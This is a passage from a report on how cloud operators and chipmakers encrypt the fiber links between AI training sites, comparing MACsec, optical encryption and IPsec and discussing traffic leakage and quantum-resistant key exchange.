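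Marvell, which sells the chips that go into such modules, gives no prices to support the argument. It says modules can reduce the cost of long-distance AI networks by up to 75%, but that figure compares modules with traditional optical equipment and doesn't measure the saving from moving MACsec.

Marvell (2026) announced two such modules in March, both with MACsec in the coherent chip. The second-generation COLORZ 800 reaches 1,000 km at 800 Gb/s. At 400 Gb/s it reaches up to 3,000 km, which would be enough to connect Wisconsin to Atlanta. The COLORZ 1600 runs at 1.6 Tb/s over distances up to 1,000 km.

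For shorter links, Converge Digest's *Marvell Expands 1.6T Optical DSP Portfolio* lists a chip called Aquila M, which combines MACsec with a simplified form of coherent optics. Marvell's *800G Campus DCI with the World's First O‑Band Coherent‑Lite DSP* shows the chip working in an 800 Gb/s module for links up to 20 km.

| Product | Encryption | Top speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell Alaska C X9340P, an Ethernet chip | MACsec | 1.6 Tb/s | Sampling since December 2022 |
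| Marvell Aquila M, a chip for campus modules | MACsec | 800 Gb/s in the module shown | Sampling planned from the first quarter of 2026 |
| Marvell COLORZ 800, second generation | MACsec | 800 Gb/s | Sampling planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Marvell COLORZ 1600 | MACsec | 1.6 Tb/s | Sampling planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Ciena WaveLogic 6 Extreme, a transponder modem | Optical | 1.6 Tb/s | Demonstrated in March 2026 |

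Sampling means sending customers early units to test before volume sales begin. Even if Marvell began sampling the COLORZ modules in July, customers have had only about five months to test them.

Operators are mostly installing an earlier kind of module. Cignal AI's *New Capabilities and Solutions for DCI*, a partly AI-written summary of a webinar by the market research firm, reports that the vast majority of 800ZR-class shipments go into links between AI sites. Cisco's Acacia unit leads by a wide margin, and Ciena and Nokia are growing quickly. Modules in the 1600ZR class are not shipping yet, although Telecompaper's *OIF launches 1.6 Tbps coherent optical interface spec* reports that the industry group OIF has published the standard.

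Nowell and Roberts list amplifiers and optical filters, but not encryption, among the features of Cisco's 800 Gb/s modules. Marvell calls its new COLORZ 800 the first 800 Gb/s module to combine MACsec with full compatibility with other makers' modules. Most of the coherent modules now carrying AI traffic therefore probably leave MACsec to the router. Moving MACsec into the module will take some work on routers, and Marvell says it is working with other companies to make their switches and routers compatible.

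### What operators say they use

Meta makes the clearest statement about encrypting an AI network. Its "backend aggregation" layer connects GPU clusters in different buildings and regions, and Meta says it secures the connections between these aggregation layers with MACsec. It doesn't mention optical encryption. If Meta uses none, someone tapping the fiber could measure frame sizes and load, although the routers would hide the servers' addresses.

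Meta also chose switches with large buffers for these longer connections, partly to support priority flow control (PFC). The leak from PFC frames could therefore affect Meta's links if its switches send those frames outside MACsec.

Microsoft's *Encryption overview* says that the company applies MACsec whenever "Azure customer traffic" moves between data centers, and that MACsec is on by default for all Azure traffic within and between regions. Microsoft describes the Fairwater sites as part of Azure, so the policy may well cover the AI WAN, but the page doesn't name that network. AI links often use separate equipment, so a setting on Microsoft's general backbone might not automatically apply to them. In a slide on training across several sites, Ciena (2026) lists dedicated routers, amplifier systems and transponders.

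Oracle similarly says that it uses MACsec on all backbone connections between its cloud regions. It too leaves open whether a separate network for AI clusters would count as part of the backbone.

Amazon reports the most layers. AWS's *Implementing encryption in transit across connectivity patterns with VPC Encryption Controls* says that "optical encryption and MACsec encryption" are on by default for all traffic within and between regions. Amazon also encrypts traffic between customers' virtual networks in different regions with AES-256 before it leaves Amazon's buildings, so that traffic is encrypted at least twice.

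Amazon's wording is broad enough to include AI training, but the company doesn't say whether every link has both optical encryption and MACsec, or whether some have only optical encryption and others only MACsec. Any link with only MACsec would still reveal how much traffic it carries.

Google relies on encryption closer to the servers. Google (2017) said that its internal system automatically encrypts every protocol when traffic leaves a physical boundary under its control, such as on a link between data centers. More recently, Google Cloud said that the company uses PSP within and between data centers, except on the special high-speed links between chips inside its AI supercomputers. Traffic between sites would normally cross the ordinary network instead. Google Cloud describes no MACsec or optical encryption underneath PSP on the links between sites. If Google uses neither, someone tapping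 a link could learn more from its traffic than from Meta's, because PSP leaves the servers' addresses readable.

No AI laboratory appears to have published how it encrypts the links between its training sites. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* introduces a protocol that OpenAI developed with Microsoft, NVIDIA and others, but presents it as a way to make training networks faster and more resilient rather than to encrypt them. Laboratories often train in cloud companies' data centers, where the cloud company probably chooses the encryption.

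### Cost or exposure?

Bandwidth can't explain why operators prefer MACsec. Optical encryption adds no bytes, and on large packets the overheads of MACsec and IPsec differ by about half a percent of the line rate. Delay can't explain it either, at least over hundreds of kilometers.

Exposure doesn't explain operators' choices much better. An operator that wanted above all to hide its traffic patterns would choose fixed-rate optical encryption or turn on a privacy channel. Microsoft says it uses MACsec to prevent snooping, wiretapping and man-in-the-middle attacks, which concern the content. Adva advertises optical encryption as a way to hide communication patterns, but it is selling to defense agencies and other high-security customers. The cloud companies may not consider the size of a transfer very secret, especially when satellite photographs and their own press releases already reveal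 so much about the sites.

Equipment cost and operating effort fit the evidence better. Cloud companies increasingly plug coherent modules into their switches, which removes the separate transponder that has usually handled optical encryption. MACsec runs in the switch and works the same way on dark fiber and leased wavelengths. It also has a standard key-agreement protocol, which FlexOsec lacks, so operators can more easily mix equipment from several makers.

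How operators obtain fiber may strengthen this preference. According to Cignal AI's summary, large cloud companies now buy whole amplifier systems as managed services from local operators. A cloud company that encrypts in its own switches can change suppliers along the route without changing how it handles keys.

IPsec is the one option where performance probably matters. A gateway for several terabits per second would be large and expensive, and MACsec can already encrypt a link between two routers. Cignal AI's analyst also says that little IP runs on the networks that join AI clusters, but this can't be true everywhere, since Meta uses ordinary internet routing protocols between its regions.

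Amazon is a partial exception because it pays for optical encryption as well as MACsec, and it doesn't explain why. It may want to hide traffic patterns, or it may have bought different equipment for different links over the years. Unless companies publish their reasons, we can only infer from what they install that equipment and convenience drive their choices.

### Recorded traffic and quantum-resistant keys

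An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and wait for a computer that can decrypt it, which Mplify calls "store now, decrypt later". The danger comes mainly from the key exchange, in which the two ends agree on a key, because common methods depend on problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve. AES is much less vulnerable, particularly with 256-bit keys, so all three layers can keep AES-GCM and change only the key exchange.

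IPsec has the clearest route to quantum resistance. Mplify cites two IETF standards. RFC 8784 lets the gateways mix in a secret key that they received separately, so an attacker who breaks the ordinary key exchange still lacks that key. RFC 9370 lets them run several key exchanges and combine the results. If one uses a quantum-resistant method such as ML-KEM, which NIST has standardized, the attacker would have to break that too. Google's ALTS, which sets up the keys for PSP, also combines an older exchange with a quantum-safe one and supports ML-KEM.

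MACsec may need less change. If an operator installs the long-term key by hand, the key-agreement protocol uses only symmetric ciphers, and Mplify counts such methods as already resistant to quantum computers. But a thief who later obtained the long-term key could use it to decrypt the data keys in recorded key-agreement messages, and then the traffic. Operators can reduce this risk by changing the key often, for example by using a separate key server. Operators that set up MACsec with digital certificates have to replace the public-key methods behind the certificates.

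At the optical layer, the key exchange depends on the manufacturer, because ITU-T doesn't specify one. Ciena's 1.6 Tb/s demonstration supported NIST-approved quantum-resistant algorithms. It also accepted keys from quantum key distribution, which sends keys as faint light signals and can detect interception.

How much traffic an attacker would have to store depends partly on what the encryption hides. The eight links in the training example can carry 69 petabytes a day in each direction. Fixed-rate optical encryption would hide when anything important was crossing, so the attacker would have to keep it all. With MACsec or IPsec, the attacker could wait for a large one-way transfer that looked like a checkpoint and keep only that transfer and the messages that set up its key. For a trillion-parameter model, the transfer might be 2 to 14 TB. Model weights may be worth little by the time anyone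 can decrypt them, but personal records in the training data could stay sensitive for decades.
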